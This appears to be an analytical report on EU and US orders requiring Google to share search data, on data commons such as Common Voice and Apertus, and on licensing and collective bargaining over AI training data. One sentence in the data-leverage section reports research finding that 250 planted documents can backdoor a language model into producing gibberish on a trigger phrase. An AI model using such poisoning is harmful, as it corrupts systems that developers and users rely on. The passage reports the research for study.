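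The Commission published a draft of its measures in April 2026. Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google scientist, responded that the company's security testers had identified users in less than two hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*. Desfontaines replies that the testers ignored the contracts and audits, used more resources than a real recipient would, and mostly didn't confirm that they had found the right people. They also looked for the worst cases, while the Commission asked how often an attacker would succeed against a chosen person, a random record or a large number of users.

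Both sides have a stake in this argument, since Google would prefer not to share and Desfontaines is defending a method he designed. But he acknowledges that some of Google's tests exposed real problems and that the Commission changed the rules as a result. It raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000, enlarged the regions and, by his account, left out all sponsored results.

Other critics had less to gain from attacking the draft. MediaLaws' *Search data privacy and the limits of heuristics* quotes the independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who called the technical measures "not adequate for this volume, scale and privacy landscape in 2026". In TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying* (2026), a representative of Brave, a search engine that competes with Google, said the draft wouldn't protect users. Brave's criticism is especially telling because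 the company could benefit from the data. These comments concern the April draft, so they don't show whether the stricter July rules are safe.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, commented on the draft in May. Its chair, Talus (2026), sent the Commission a letter that welcomed several of the technical measures but did not give a general endorsement. The board asked the Commission to make clear that changes to the data itself must provide most of the protection, with contracts covering only the small risk that remains. The July decision gives technical measures a "prominent role", as the board had requested. The board also warned that including chatbots could affect both how companies reuse the data and how someone might identify users. It said the method might not be enough to anonymise data in other settings, so governments shouldn't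 copy it for medical or financial records without new tests.

Even with these changes, privacy depends partly on whether the recipients keep their promises. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The European Commission's Search Data Trust Fall* argued that the draft would work only if both the technical and contractual protections held. A company that breaks its contract can lose access to the data. That threat strongly deters a search engine that relies on the data, but is weaker for a curious employee or a company that has already decided to give up on search.

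Google said in July that the order would expose private searches to "unfamiliar companies", according to Fortune's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals by 2027* (2026). Google appealed in September, arguing that the order lacks adequate safeguards and that users haven't consented, as Euronews reports in *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

Appealing a Commission decision doesn't automatically suspend it. The EU's courts can suspend it while they consider the case, but the company must show that it faces serious harm that a later victory couldn't repair. Google can reasonably argue that nobody can take back private searches once they have leaked. However, its users would suffer most of that harm, and the courts normally look for harm to the applicant. The January deadline stands unless the courts suspend the order.

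### The American judgment

The American order is a remedy for illegal conduct. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, mainly through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Those contracts gave Google more queries, and therefore more data, than its rivals had. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some of the data with rivals.

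The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) gives rights to any "qualified competitor", which can be an existing or potential provider of a search engine, search advertising or an AI product that answers questions on a wide range of topics. The company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. It must prove all this again every year.

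A qualified competitor can get information from Google's *index*, the database of web pages that its search engine looks through. This includes each page's address, when Google first found it and last visited it, and a score for how likely it is to be spam. The competitor still has to collect the text of the pages itself.

Google must also share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, two systems that help it rank results, but it keeps the systems themselves. It must release the data at least twice, and the court will decide the exact number. The price for both the index information and the user data is Google's marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying it.

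The judgment also requires *syndication*, in which a competitor sends Google a user's query and shows Google's results on its own site. Each licence lasts five years. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries, and the limit falls after that. The competitor chooses which queries to send, so it would make sense to answer the common ones itself and use Google for the rare ones.

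Syndication could let AI developers train models on Google's results. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta agreed with Google that competitors must not train language models on syndicated results. The rule for the index and user data is looser. Competitors may use these only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product, but Mehta interprets this to include improving their algorithms. An AI company could therefore argue that it may train its chatbot on the shared user data. The EU forbids training general-purpose models on such data.

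A technical committee of five experts helps enforce the judgment. The federal government, a group of states and Google choose one member each, and those members select the other two. The committee can interview Google's staff, inspect its source code and investigate complaints, and Google pays for its work. It also advises the plaintiff governments on how to protect users' privacy before Google releases their data. The committee gives the judge technical help that most courts lack, but Google can still object to its recommendations in court.

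The judgment took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years. A competitor that signs a syndication licence near the end of that period keeps it for the full five years, so Google can't escape the duty by dragging out negotiations.

Both sides have appealed. Google disputes the finding that it broke the law, the orders to share data and results, and the inclusion of AI products. The government defends those orders but argues that Mehta was wrong not to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October. If the court overturns the finding that Google broke the law, the orders to share data will lose their legal basis.

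### How the two orders compare

| | EU decision | US judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Fixed anonymisation steps, contracts and audits | Governments choose safeguards with the technical committee |
| Price of the data | Extra cost of sharing plus a limited return | Marginal cost |
| Who decides eligibility | Google, using the Commission's criteria | The governments that sued, advised by the committee |
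| Minimum size | 50,000 monthly EU users, plus two years in the market or €50 million raised | None |
| Releases of user data | Daily | At least two |
| Google's search results | Not available through the order | Up to 40% of queries in the first year, then less |
| Use in AI | Search functions only | AI products that answer questions, but no training on syndicated results |

The EU's method for protecting privacy is easier to assess because the Commission has published the steps and outsiders can criticise them. The American approach leaves more to the committee and the governments. That could produce better safeguards or just take longer. Mehta expected the user data to contain highly sensitive information even after the committee and the governments had applied their protections.

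The American rules on eligibility are better for newcomers. A well-designed search engine with 5,000 users and a credible business plan could qualify in the United States but not in the EU. It is also sensible to have public authorities decide who qualifies, instead of the company that would face the new competition. But the EU's fixed criteria are predictable, so a company with several million users in Europe can be fairly sure that it meets the size test.

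A strict reading of marginal cost could also make the American data cheaper, because once Google has prepared a dataset for one company, sending a copy to another costs very little. The EU lets Google spread the set-up costs over its customers, which is fairer to Google but more expensive for a small buyer.

Both orders create a risk of *free-riding*, in which a rival relies on Google's work instead of investing in its own. The risk is greatest with syndication, because a company could put its logo on Google's results and never build a search engine. The falling limit directly addresses this. Five years seems realistic, since Brave, as Mehta notes, began serving results only from its own index within about two years.

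Rivals could also free-ride on the EU's data. The records show which pages Google listed for each query and in what order, so a rival could store and reuse those lists. The Commission therefore forbids companies from systematically copying Google's results. The seven-day delay makes copied lists less useful for news, and the five-year limit gives companies a reason to develop their own technology. An auditor could look for copying by comparing a rival's results with Google's, although two good search engines will return similar results for many searches even without copying.

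In the United States, Google wanted companies to recertify every year, warning that they might qualify for its data, abandon their plans to compete and sell it. The governments suing Google called this unnecessary red tape and said audits would be enough. Judge Mehta sided with Google because an audit might find the problem only after the data had been sold. He also banned resale unless the committee or the court allows it, which leaves room for joint ventures. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a search company may need an AI company as a partner.

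The orders could also weaken Google's incentive to improve, if rivals learned from every improvement within a week. The Commission answers that Google keeps its algorithms and has more detailed data than anyone else. This is a good answer for the near future, while Google's lead in data is so large.

### How to tell whether rivals improve

The number of buyers will be an early sign of whether the order is working, and it was enough to show that Google's first dataset had failed. But sales can't show whether the data improved anyone's search engine. To test that, a search company could train two versions of its ranking system, one with Google's data and one without, and assign users to them at random. It could also have people judge the results of rare searches without knowing which version produced them.

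In a similar experiment, the economist Tobias Klein and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much data it used. The engine could match the quality of Google's non-personalised results when it had enough data, and its shortfall came mostly from less popular searches. This supports the reasoning behind the EU's order, especially its attempt to keep rare queries in the dataset.

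Research on a larger rival is less encouraging. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues used Microsoft's search logs to estimate that the market share of its search engine, Bing, would rise only slightly if it received Google's click and query data. They also paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third chose to keep using it afterwards. One possible explanation for these results is that extra data helps a small search engine much more than a big one, and that many people stay with Google because they have never seriously tried anything else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supports the EU's order but doubts that data sharing alone will make Google's position much easier to challenge.

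Changes in market share will be hard to attribute to the shared data, because chatbots are changing how people search and the Commission has also ordered Google to open Android phones to rival AI assistants from July 2027. Comparing languages would help to isolate the data's effect, since the European records will contain a great deal of Polish and very little Japanese. If a rival search engine's answers to rare Polish queries improved much more than its answers to rare Japanese ones after January 2027, the shared data would be the most likely reason.

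Researchers should also measure how many queries a rival answers from its own index. If an American competitor's use of Google's results fell from 40% of queries to none, with no loss of quality, that would be good evidence that syndication had helped it become independent. If it used Google's results as much as the order allowed every year and then closed when its licence ended, the order would only have postponed its failure. If rivals became as good as Google but people still didn't switch, the remaining obstacle would probably be the default settings, which would strengthen the US government's case for banning payments for default placement.

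## Datasets held in common

In a *data commons*, a community, or somebody acting for it, holds a dataset for shared use. The community's rules cover who contributes, what users may do with the data, who maintains it and what happens to people who break the rules. A commons doesn't depend on an order to share data. Such an order lasts only until a court or regulator lifts it, and the company that hands over the copies keeps collecting more.

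A dataset that anyone can download is a commons in this sense only if someone looks after it. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. In late 2023, Stanford researchers found that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew it and published a cleaned version eight months later, but couldn't recall the copies that developers already had. Garrido-Merchán contrasts LAION-5B with Common Voice, a multilingual collection of recorded speech run by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

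### Ostrom's principles applied to Common Voice

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each keeps all the profit from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Elinor Ostrom answered that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, and identified eight features that those that lasted tended to share.

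A Common Voice volunteer reads a sentence aloud, and other volunteers vote on whether the recording matches the text. Mozilla dedicates the recordings to the public domain, so anyone may train a model on them, but users must promise not to try to identify the speakers.

| Ostrom's principle | Common Voice |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Clear about what counts as a valid recording, but open to any contributor or user |
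| Rules that suit local conditions and match contributions to benefits | Language communities supply their own sentences, but users needn't contribute |
| A say in the rules for the people they affect | Volunteers shape their own language's collection, but Mozilla chooses the licence |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Volunteers check recordings, but nobody checks what users do with them |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Voters reject bad recordings, but Mozilla has little hold over someone who misuses a copy |
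| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Volunteers can raise problems in public forums, and Mozilla has the last word |
| Official recognition of the right to organise | A non-profit runs the project under ordinary law |
| Several layers of organisation | Language communities work within one international project |

Common Voice is good at producing data but has little control over how people use it. Such weak control would ruin a fishery, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. But copying a recording does not use it up, so a download quota would not help preserve the dataset.

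The scarce resources in a data commons are the work and money that keep it usable. Somebody has to check new material, record where it came from, answer legal complaints and run the servers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia on donations, reported in 2025 that its bandwidth use for media downloads had risen 50% since the start of 2024, largely because of programs collecting data for AI.

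A data commons can punish users who break its rules only by refusing to supply future versions, whereas a fishing village can keep an offender's boat out of the harbour. A community that keeps improving its dataset therefore has more power over users than one that publishes once and stops. Unlike most data, test questions wear out, because they stop measuring ability once models have trained on the answers.

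### Four arrangements and who decides

Garrido-Merchán classifies shared AI resources by what people hold in common and by which of Ostrom's functions the institution performs. The taxonomy has ten recurring types, including open datasets and Indigenous control of data. It has no separate type for public data banks or for *data spaces*, in which many organisations keep their own data but share it under agreed rules and technical standards.

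| Arrangement | Who decides on access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The publisher, once, by choosing a licence | Copy, train and republish | Common Voice |
| Public data bank | A public or independent authority | Train for approved purposes | Mostly proposals |
| Data space | Each data holder, or a body that issues permits | Use the data under the permit or contract | European Health Data Space |
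| Community-governed collection | The community that the data come from | Whatever the community agrees to | Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings |

The European Health Data Space will let researchers and companies apply to national bodies for permits to use health records, including for training AI, mostly from March 2029. Permit holders will work inside a secure computing system and take out only anonymous results. Patients can opt out, but officials make the rules and decide who gets access, so the scheme is closer to a public service than to a commons.

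Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018. It has turned down corporate offers for the recordings because it wants Māori to benefit from language tools built on them. With a fully open release, the community could not have decided who used the recordings. Garrido-Merchán uses Indigenous data rules to show that a commons can legitimately refuse outsiders.

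### How a public data bank would work

The case for public data banks is that the first AI companies gathered their data under conditions that no longer exist. Frazier (2024), in *Unlocking AI for All*, points out that Google and Meta had data from their own products and that OpenAI copied much of the web before websites began blocking crawlers. Large companies can afford to license data now, but many newcomers can't. Adapting an existing model takes much less data than training a new one, so a data bank wouldn't have to match everything the leading companies hold.

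Governments already publish a lot of data. The American site Data.gov lists more than 300,000 datasets, but agencies didn't collect them with AI in mind. Frazier prefers the EU's Alliance for Language Technologies, which is designed around the data AI developers lack. More than 16 countries in the alliance have pledged to collect good material in European languages.

Somebody would then have to clean the data, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work this takes. The team collected 7.6 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, and had 1.8 terabytes left after filtering. The main legal problem was *licence laundering*, in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under an open licence that they had no right to grant. The team rejected several existing datasets for this reason and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels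 by hand. They used software to find web pages with Creative Commons licences, but such a licence may cover only a single photograph on the page. So people checked the 1,000 largest sites and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

After that, programs removed most text in other languages, badly scanned pages, abusive material and near-duplicates, and replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. A public data bank would need permanent staff for this, because owners change their licences and people ask for corrections.

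Under Frazier's proposal, only qualifying AI laboratories and research groups could use the data bank. An independent authority would run it so that other parts of government couldn't use the data for their own purposes. Taxpayers would presumably pay at first, and the bank might later take a share of the income from models trained on its data. Frazier leaves the harder questions open, such as when a start-up has grown too big to qualify and whether researchers must publish their findings.

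### Models trained only on open text

Kandpal and colleagues tested their dataset by training two models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. They compared the models' average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding with those of other models of about the same size.

| Model | Training text | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, first version | Open | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
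| Llama 1 7B | Includes unlicensed text | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma, second version | Open | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Includes unlicensed text | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | Includes unlicensed text | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Includes unlicensed text | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Openly licensed text was enough to match models from 2023 trained on the same number of tokens. The first Comma model's coding scores explain much of this. Without the two coding tests, it averages 58.9 and Llama 1 averages 59.9. Comma did well on academic knowledge but poorly on everyday common sense, probably because people seldom put open licences on blogs, hobby pages and sports writing.

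Quantity is the bigger problem. The filtered Common Pile contains only about 460 billion tokens, so the team had to repeat much of it to reach a trillion, and went through some sources up to 16 times when training the second model. Qwen3 was trained on nearly 80 times as many tokens as the filtered Common Pile contains. The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but closing that gap would take a very long time.

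Common Corpus is about as large as the unfiltered Common Pile and covers more languages, but it doesn't record a licence for every document. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The average score was 0.47 with the English part of Common Corpus and 0.50 with the Common Pile. The same model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages with mixed or unstated licences, averaged 0.57.

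A newer dataset, MixtureVitae, almost closed that gap with a score of 0.56. It combines openly licensed text with other material that its makers consider low-risk, and much of the dataset is synthetic maths, code and instructions. Kandpal and colleagues had excluded synthetic text because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed works can produce openly licensed ones. MixtureVitae's improvement came almost entirely from two of the 11 tests, and on the other nine it scored 0.59 against FineWeb-Edu's 0.64. The result still weakens Frazier's claim that synthetic data are a poor substitute for real data.

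KL3M, a dataset made almost entirely of government documents, came last when Kandpal and colleagues compared eight datasets. Models trained on a public data bank of only tidied-up official records would probably be weak, so the bank would also have to buy or commission more ordinary writing.

Open datasets have also proved useful outside general chatbots. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the Common Pile as part of a proposed method for reducing the risk that a model reproduces copyrighted text. Other languages have less open data. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the dataset of the same name as the largest collection of openly licensed German text. It has 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources, about a third as many tokens as the filtered Common Pile.

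### Apertus and its data rules

Apertus, the Swiss public model, was trained on public web pages unless the owner had objected, a looser rule than the Common Pile's requirement of an open licence. This allowed its developers to avoid the shortage of text and collect 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of them not in English. They trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

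Website owners can object to crawling through *robots.txt*, a file with instructions for crawlers. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team applied objections posted by January 2025 to pages from earlier years too. A newspaper that began blocking AI crawlers in 2024 could therefore have its 2019 articles removed from the training data. The team also filtered out personal information and toxic text. During training, the program ignored some tokens in each passage when it calculated the model's error. The model therefore didn't learn those tokens and had difficulty reciting whole passages, even those it had been trained on 128 times.

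Respecting the objections seems to reduce models' general ability only slightly. Dongyang Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, found almost no loss of general knowledge in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but a decline in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the training data lacked major publishers. Under the rule, silence still counts as consent, and many writers don't control the site that publishes their work.

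Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests and beat some models whose developers had released only the weights. Within months, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released Olmo 3, a fully open model that overtook Apertus in maths and coding. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, but that weaknesses on important tasks still made it less competitive. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that version 1.5, released in July, can also work with images and audio.

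The project has since found a source of user-interaction data. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can volunteer their feedback to the Apertus researchers. Donations like these are unlikely to match what a company with a billion users collects.

### Who gains most from open data

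Critics object that open data help the companies with the most compute, because anyone can use an open dataset but only a few can afford to train a large model on it and sell the result to millions of people. Garrido-Merchán also complains that rich companies take the most from a commons and contribute the least to its upkeep. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, writes that an open licence doesn't give people real access if the computers and expertise are somewhere else.

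For public text, this objection seems weak. The leading companies collected most of the Common Pile's kind of text long ago, and adding 460 billion tokens to a training set of 36 trillion would enlarge it by only 1.3%. A newcomer that wants to avoid copyright claims may have nothing else to train on. It also doesn't need many chips to use the data. If H100s run at 30% of their peak speed for 16-bit calculations, the usual format for training, the first Comma model takes about 39,000 GPU-hours to train, and small companies can get up to 50,000 free on the EU's public supercomputers.

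The objection is much stronger for data that nobody could train on before, such as hospital records or recordings of a rare language. An open release would give the leaders something new, and they could turn it into a product sooner than anyone else. This is why Te Hiku Media's refusal makes sense. Public compute would help smaller users keep up, and Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a plan for access to public-interest compute alongside better care of shared data.

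### Reciprocal licences

A *reciprocal* licence lets anyone use a work on condition that they share what they make from it. Wikipedia's share-alike licence requires people who publish an adapted article to release it under the same terms. A stricter type, *copyfarleft*, would let cooperatives and other commons use a work freely but require ordinary companies to negotiate terms. If such conditions applied to models, a company that trained on shared data would have to share its model too.

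It isn't clear whether share-alike conditions apply to a model trained on licensed text, because a court would have to decide that the model is an adaptation of that text. Where copyright law already allows training without permission, the developer doesn't need the licence and can ignore its conditions. Share-alike duties also usually begin only when somebody distributes the adapted work, so a company that keeps its weights private and sells only answers could argue that it hasn't distributed the model.

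Legal uncertainty can hurt the people who want to share. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two versions of a medical-text model. One was trained on all the available articles, including 1,226 with restrictive licences or none. Its developer kept that version private because the law on releasing such weights was unsettled, and published a version fine-tuned only on permissively licensed articles. A company selling access to a closed model would not have faced this choice, because it would not have released the weights.

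Excluding all share-alike text removes a large source of training data. Share-alike text includes Wikipedia and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which, together with Wikipedia's sister projects, supplied about 22% of the first Comma model's main training mix. KL3M excludes share-alike text, which is why it consists almost entirely of government documents.

### Tiered access and fees

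A data bank could give researchers and small companies free access and charge or exclude large companies. It would have to check who owns each applicant and decide what happens if a large company later buys a start-up that has the data. One leaked copy would defeat these restrictions. The bank could prevent most leaks by making users train their models on the bank's computers, as the European Health Data Space will, but it would then need enough chips for everyone it admits.

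Tiers also conflict with the usual definition of open data, which forbids discrimination between users. Kandpal and colleagues left out works with non-commercial licences for this reason, so data in a tiered bank couldn't go into a collection like theirs.

Fees raise the question of how much a dataset contributed to a model's income. Suppose a data bank charges 0.1% of a user's yearly AI revenue above €100 million. A start-up with €5 million in revenue pays nothing, and a company with €20 billion pays €19.9 million. The large company could reduce its bill by bundling the model with office software and attributing most of the price to the software. If it already had a copy of the data, it could also deny using it, and the data bank would struggle to prove that it had.

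Charging for service is easier to enforce. Since 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation has sold heavy users such as Google a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia's content, while the articles remain free. The foundation doesn't have to show that anyone trained a model, because it can turn off the feed if a customer stops paying. Companies can still crawl the site for nothing, so the price can't rise much above what the convenience is worth to them. The fee can therefore help with upkeep, but it won't do much to reduce a large company's advantage.

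## Licensing and collective bargaining over data

The Wikimedia Foundation can't charge much for its feed of Wikipedia, because anyone can copy the site for free. Publishers, artists and forum users face the same limit unless they can stop developers from using their work. Even a legal right to refuse gives most of them little bargaining power individually, because hardly anyone produces enough data for a developer to notice its absence.

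In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argue that a person who threatens to withhold data has effectively no bargaining power, because a few examples probably make no difference to the finished model. A writer who has published a million words accounts for less than a ten-millionth of a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

Large producers have a similar problem if their data overlap. Suppose two news archives cover the same events. A developer would earn $100 million a year from a news assistant trained on either archive alone, and $110 million from one trained on both. The developer loses only $10 million if one archive refuses to license its data, but $110 million if both refuse. Joint bargaining would therefore give the archives more leverage, which is also why it worries competition authorities, since two sellers who agree on a price may be running a cartel.

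### Trusts, cooperatives, unions and collecting societies

| Organisation | Who holds the rights | Who owes duties to whom | How the group refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees control the data or the rights to it | Trustees must act only in the beneficiaries' interests | Trustees deny access or end a licence |
| Data cooperative | Usually the members, who license their data through it | Directors answer to members, who normally have one vote each | Members vote down a deal or withdraw their own data |
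| Union | The members or their employers | Officers must represent the members fairly | Members stop work |
| Collecting society | The society, or members who let it license their works | The society must collect royalties and pay them out | Often it can't refuse a user who pays |

Collecting societies have licensed music for more than a century. Under a court settlement with the government, the American society ASCAP must license anyone who applies, and a judge sets the fee if ASCAP and the applicant can't agree. This protects small broadcasters from discrimination, but it also prevents ASCAP from organising a boycott. Cooperatives let each person decide more for themselves. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative, choose which research projects may use their records.

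A union's power comes mostly from its members' ability to withhold future work. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Studios usually own the scripts, so the writers couldn't withdraw old ones, but they could stop producing new ones. American competition law lets employees bargain together, but freelance illustrators who agreed on a minimum price for training data might be breaking it.

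Chan and colleagues propose a national data trust with a board of trustees that represents many parts of society and reports to the legislature. The trust would collect web pages and people's ratings of models' answers, then license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. It would also check that developers who sign up train only on its data. But developers can copy the same web pages themselves, so the trust could withhold them only if regulation prevented this copying. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that synthetic data could make human data less important. A trust strong enough to succeed would be a single authority deciding who gets the data, which would put it at risk of capture.

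### How many people have to take part

*Data leverage* is the power to reduce a model's value, or a company's lead, by withholding data, sending it to a competitor or altering it.

Withholding ordinary text takes enormous participation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the model's average prediction error, and N and D are again its parameters and training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the error is about 1.86. If the owners of a random 30% of the text withdrew it, the formula predicts that the error would rise by about 0.5%. Losing half would raise it by 1%, and losing 90% by 4%. Small changes in this error can matter to customers, but a developer could probably make up for the smaller strikes with a bigger model.

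The formula treats all text as interchangeable, which is wrong for specialised fields. Fan and colleagues' models did worse at biomedicine when trained without major publishers' text, so a few medical publishers may have more leverage than millions of bloggers.

Giving data to a competitor can work with fewer people than withholding it. In 2021 Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht simulated users who gave copies of their data to a small competitor of the company that had collected it. In some cases, contributions from 20% of users brought the competitor 80% of the way to the original company's best performance. The first data a model gets improves it the most, so users' data helps a competitor that has little data more than withholding it would hurt a company that has plenty.

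Altering data takes even fewer people if the aim is narrow. Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner simulated music fans who placed one song at chosen points in their playlists. The fans controlled less than 0.01% of the training data, yet the recommendation system suggested the song up to 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. About the same number was needed for small and large models. But developers can filter out such material, and people who plant it may be breaking the law.

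Outside simulations, the company that runs a website may overrule its contributors. In 2024 some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, deleted or defaced their answers after the site made a deal with OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the users. The users couldn't revoke the licence they had published under, and they didn't control the servers that held their answers.

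### How payment can weaken a threat to leave

Most campaigns ask developers to pay for data. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, show that payment can cause creators to lose some of their customers. They model a marketplace, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' pictures and also uses them to train an AI that generates pictures. Creators can leave and take their data with them.

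If the site pays nothing for data, creators stay only while their pictures sell. The site therefore keeps the price of those pictures low enough for the weaker creator to sell enough to cover costs, because losing that creator's data would make its AI worse. If the site must share its AI income, the weaker creator will stay even without selling anything. The site then raises the price of creators' pictures to push customers towards its AI, which earns more because it can match each customer's taste.

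Suppose, using invented values, that two creators' work has qualities of 0.6 and 0.8, creators receive 30% of the revenue, each creator's cost of staying on the site equals 4% of their work's quality, and the AI is worthless without their data. In Luo and colleagues' model, the weaker creator then serves 20% of customers if the site pays nothing for data and none if it pays, but earns about four times as much with payment. Customers are worse off when the site pays, because it captures nearly everything they would have gained.

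The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. A chatbot developer that has already copied the pictures and trained on them has no such reason to protect creators' sales.

### The licensing paradox

Stronger rights for creators can reduce competition among developers. If every developer had to pay $100 million a year for content, a large company could easily absorb the expense, but it could put a small one out of business.

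| | Large developer | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Fixed bill | $100 million (0.5% of revenue) | $100 million (200% of revenue) |
| Fee of 0.5% of revenue | $100 million | $250,000 |

If the bill is fixed, the entrant closes and creators collect $100 million from the large developer, whereas with the percentage fee the entrant survives and creators collect $100.25 million. Creators lose nothing by charging the entrant less, because it could never have paid the fixed bill. A percentage fee is also due after a company has customers, while a fixed bill may be due before it has trained a model.

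Fees set as a percentage of revenue take a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. A 5% fee takes half the profit of a company with a 10% profit margin, but only a tenth of the profit of one with a 50% margin. New companies often have thin margins, so exempting the first few million dollars of revenue would help them. Percentage fees also raise the cost of each sale, and customers will pay part of that increase.

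Large developers might even benefit from establishing that everyone must pay. American courts weigh several factors when they decide whether unlicensed copying is *fair use*, and one is whether it harms the market for the work. Lemley and Noti-Victor, two law professors, point out that licensing deals help prove that a market for training data exists. A big developer that signs such deals therefore weakens both its own defence in court and that of its smaller rivals. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence", and want judges to give such deals little weight. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending copyright cases.

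Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that copyright owners seldom sue small developers. If a lawsuit costs $10 million and the start-up could pay at most $2 million, suing makes no sense even if the owner is certain to win. Nearly all the defendants are rich companies, which supports this argument. Jing, a former investigator at the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that collecting societies could make it worthwhile to pursue small developers, because they could send thousands of standard claims at little cost.

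Some owners also sue for reasons other than money. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, cites Westlaw, a legal database whose owner refused a small competitor a licence and then sued it out of business. So Jing's argument is persuasive when a newspaper sues a chatbot company, but much weaker when an owner wants to remove a rival.

US law on training AI with copyrighted work is still unsettled. In late 2025, Lemley and Noti-Victor counted more than 40 pending lawsuits, and developers had won on fair use in the two that had decided the question. Anthropic, one of those developers, still agreed to pay authors about $3,000 a book because it had downloaded pirated copies, a total of $1.5 billion that few start-ups could have survived paying.

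### Private deals and posted terms

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 publicly known data deals, 24 of them with OpenAI as the buyer. The parties kept the price secret in 57 deals, and only six deals gave a share of revenue to the people who had made the material. News Corp licensed its material for about $250 million over five years. Reddit had sold $203 million of data licences by early 2024 and paid none of that money to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

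Radsch argues that secrecy hinders collective bargaining, because publishers that can't see each other's terms don't know what to ask for. Secrecy also makes it hard for competition authorities to tell whether a deal favours one developer.

An exclusive deal can earn the seller more than licensing to several developers. Suppose two developers would each pay $50 million for an archive that both can use, but one would pay $120 million to have it alone. The owner earns $20 million more by selling only to that developer. Jing considers exclusivity a longer-lasting threat to competition than the cost of licences. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, adds that volume discounts or early access can have similar effects without formal exclusivity. Sellers reply that an archive is their property and that income from exclusive deals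 pays for the next year's reporting. Truly exclusive deals are rare, so the danger is mainly with archives that have no good substitute.

Private deals also leave out most of the web. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, argues that only large owners can make such deals. If each contract cost $100 to arrange, deals with 10 million website owners would cost $1 billion, not counting payments to the owners.

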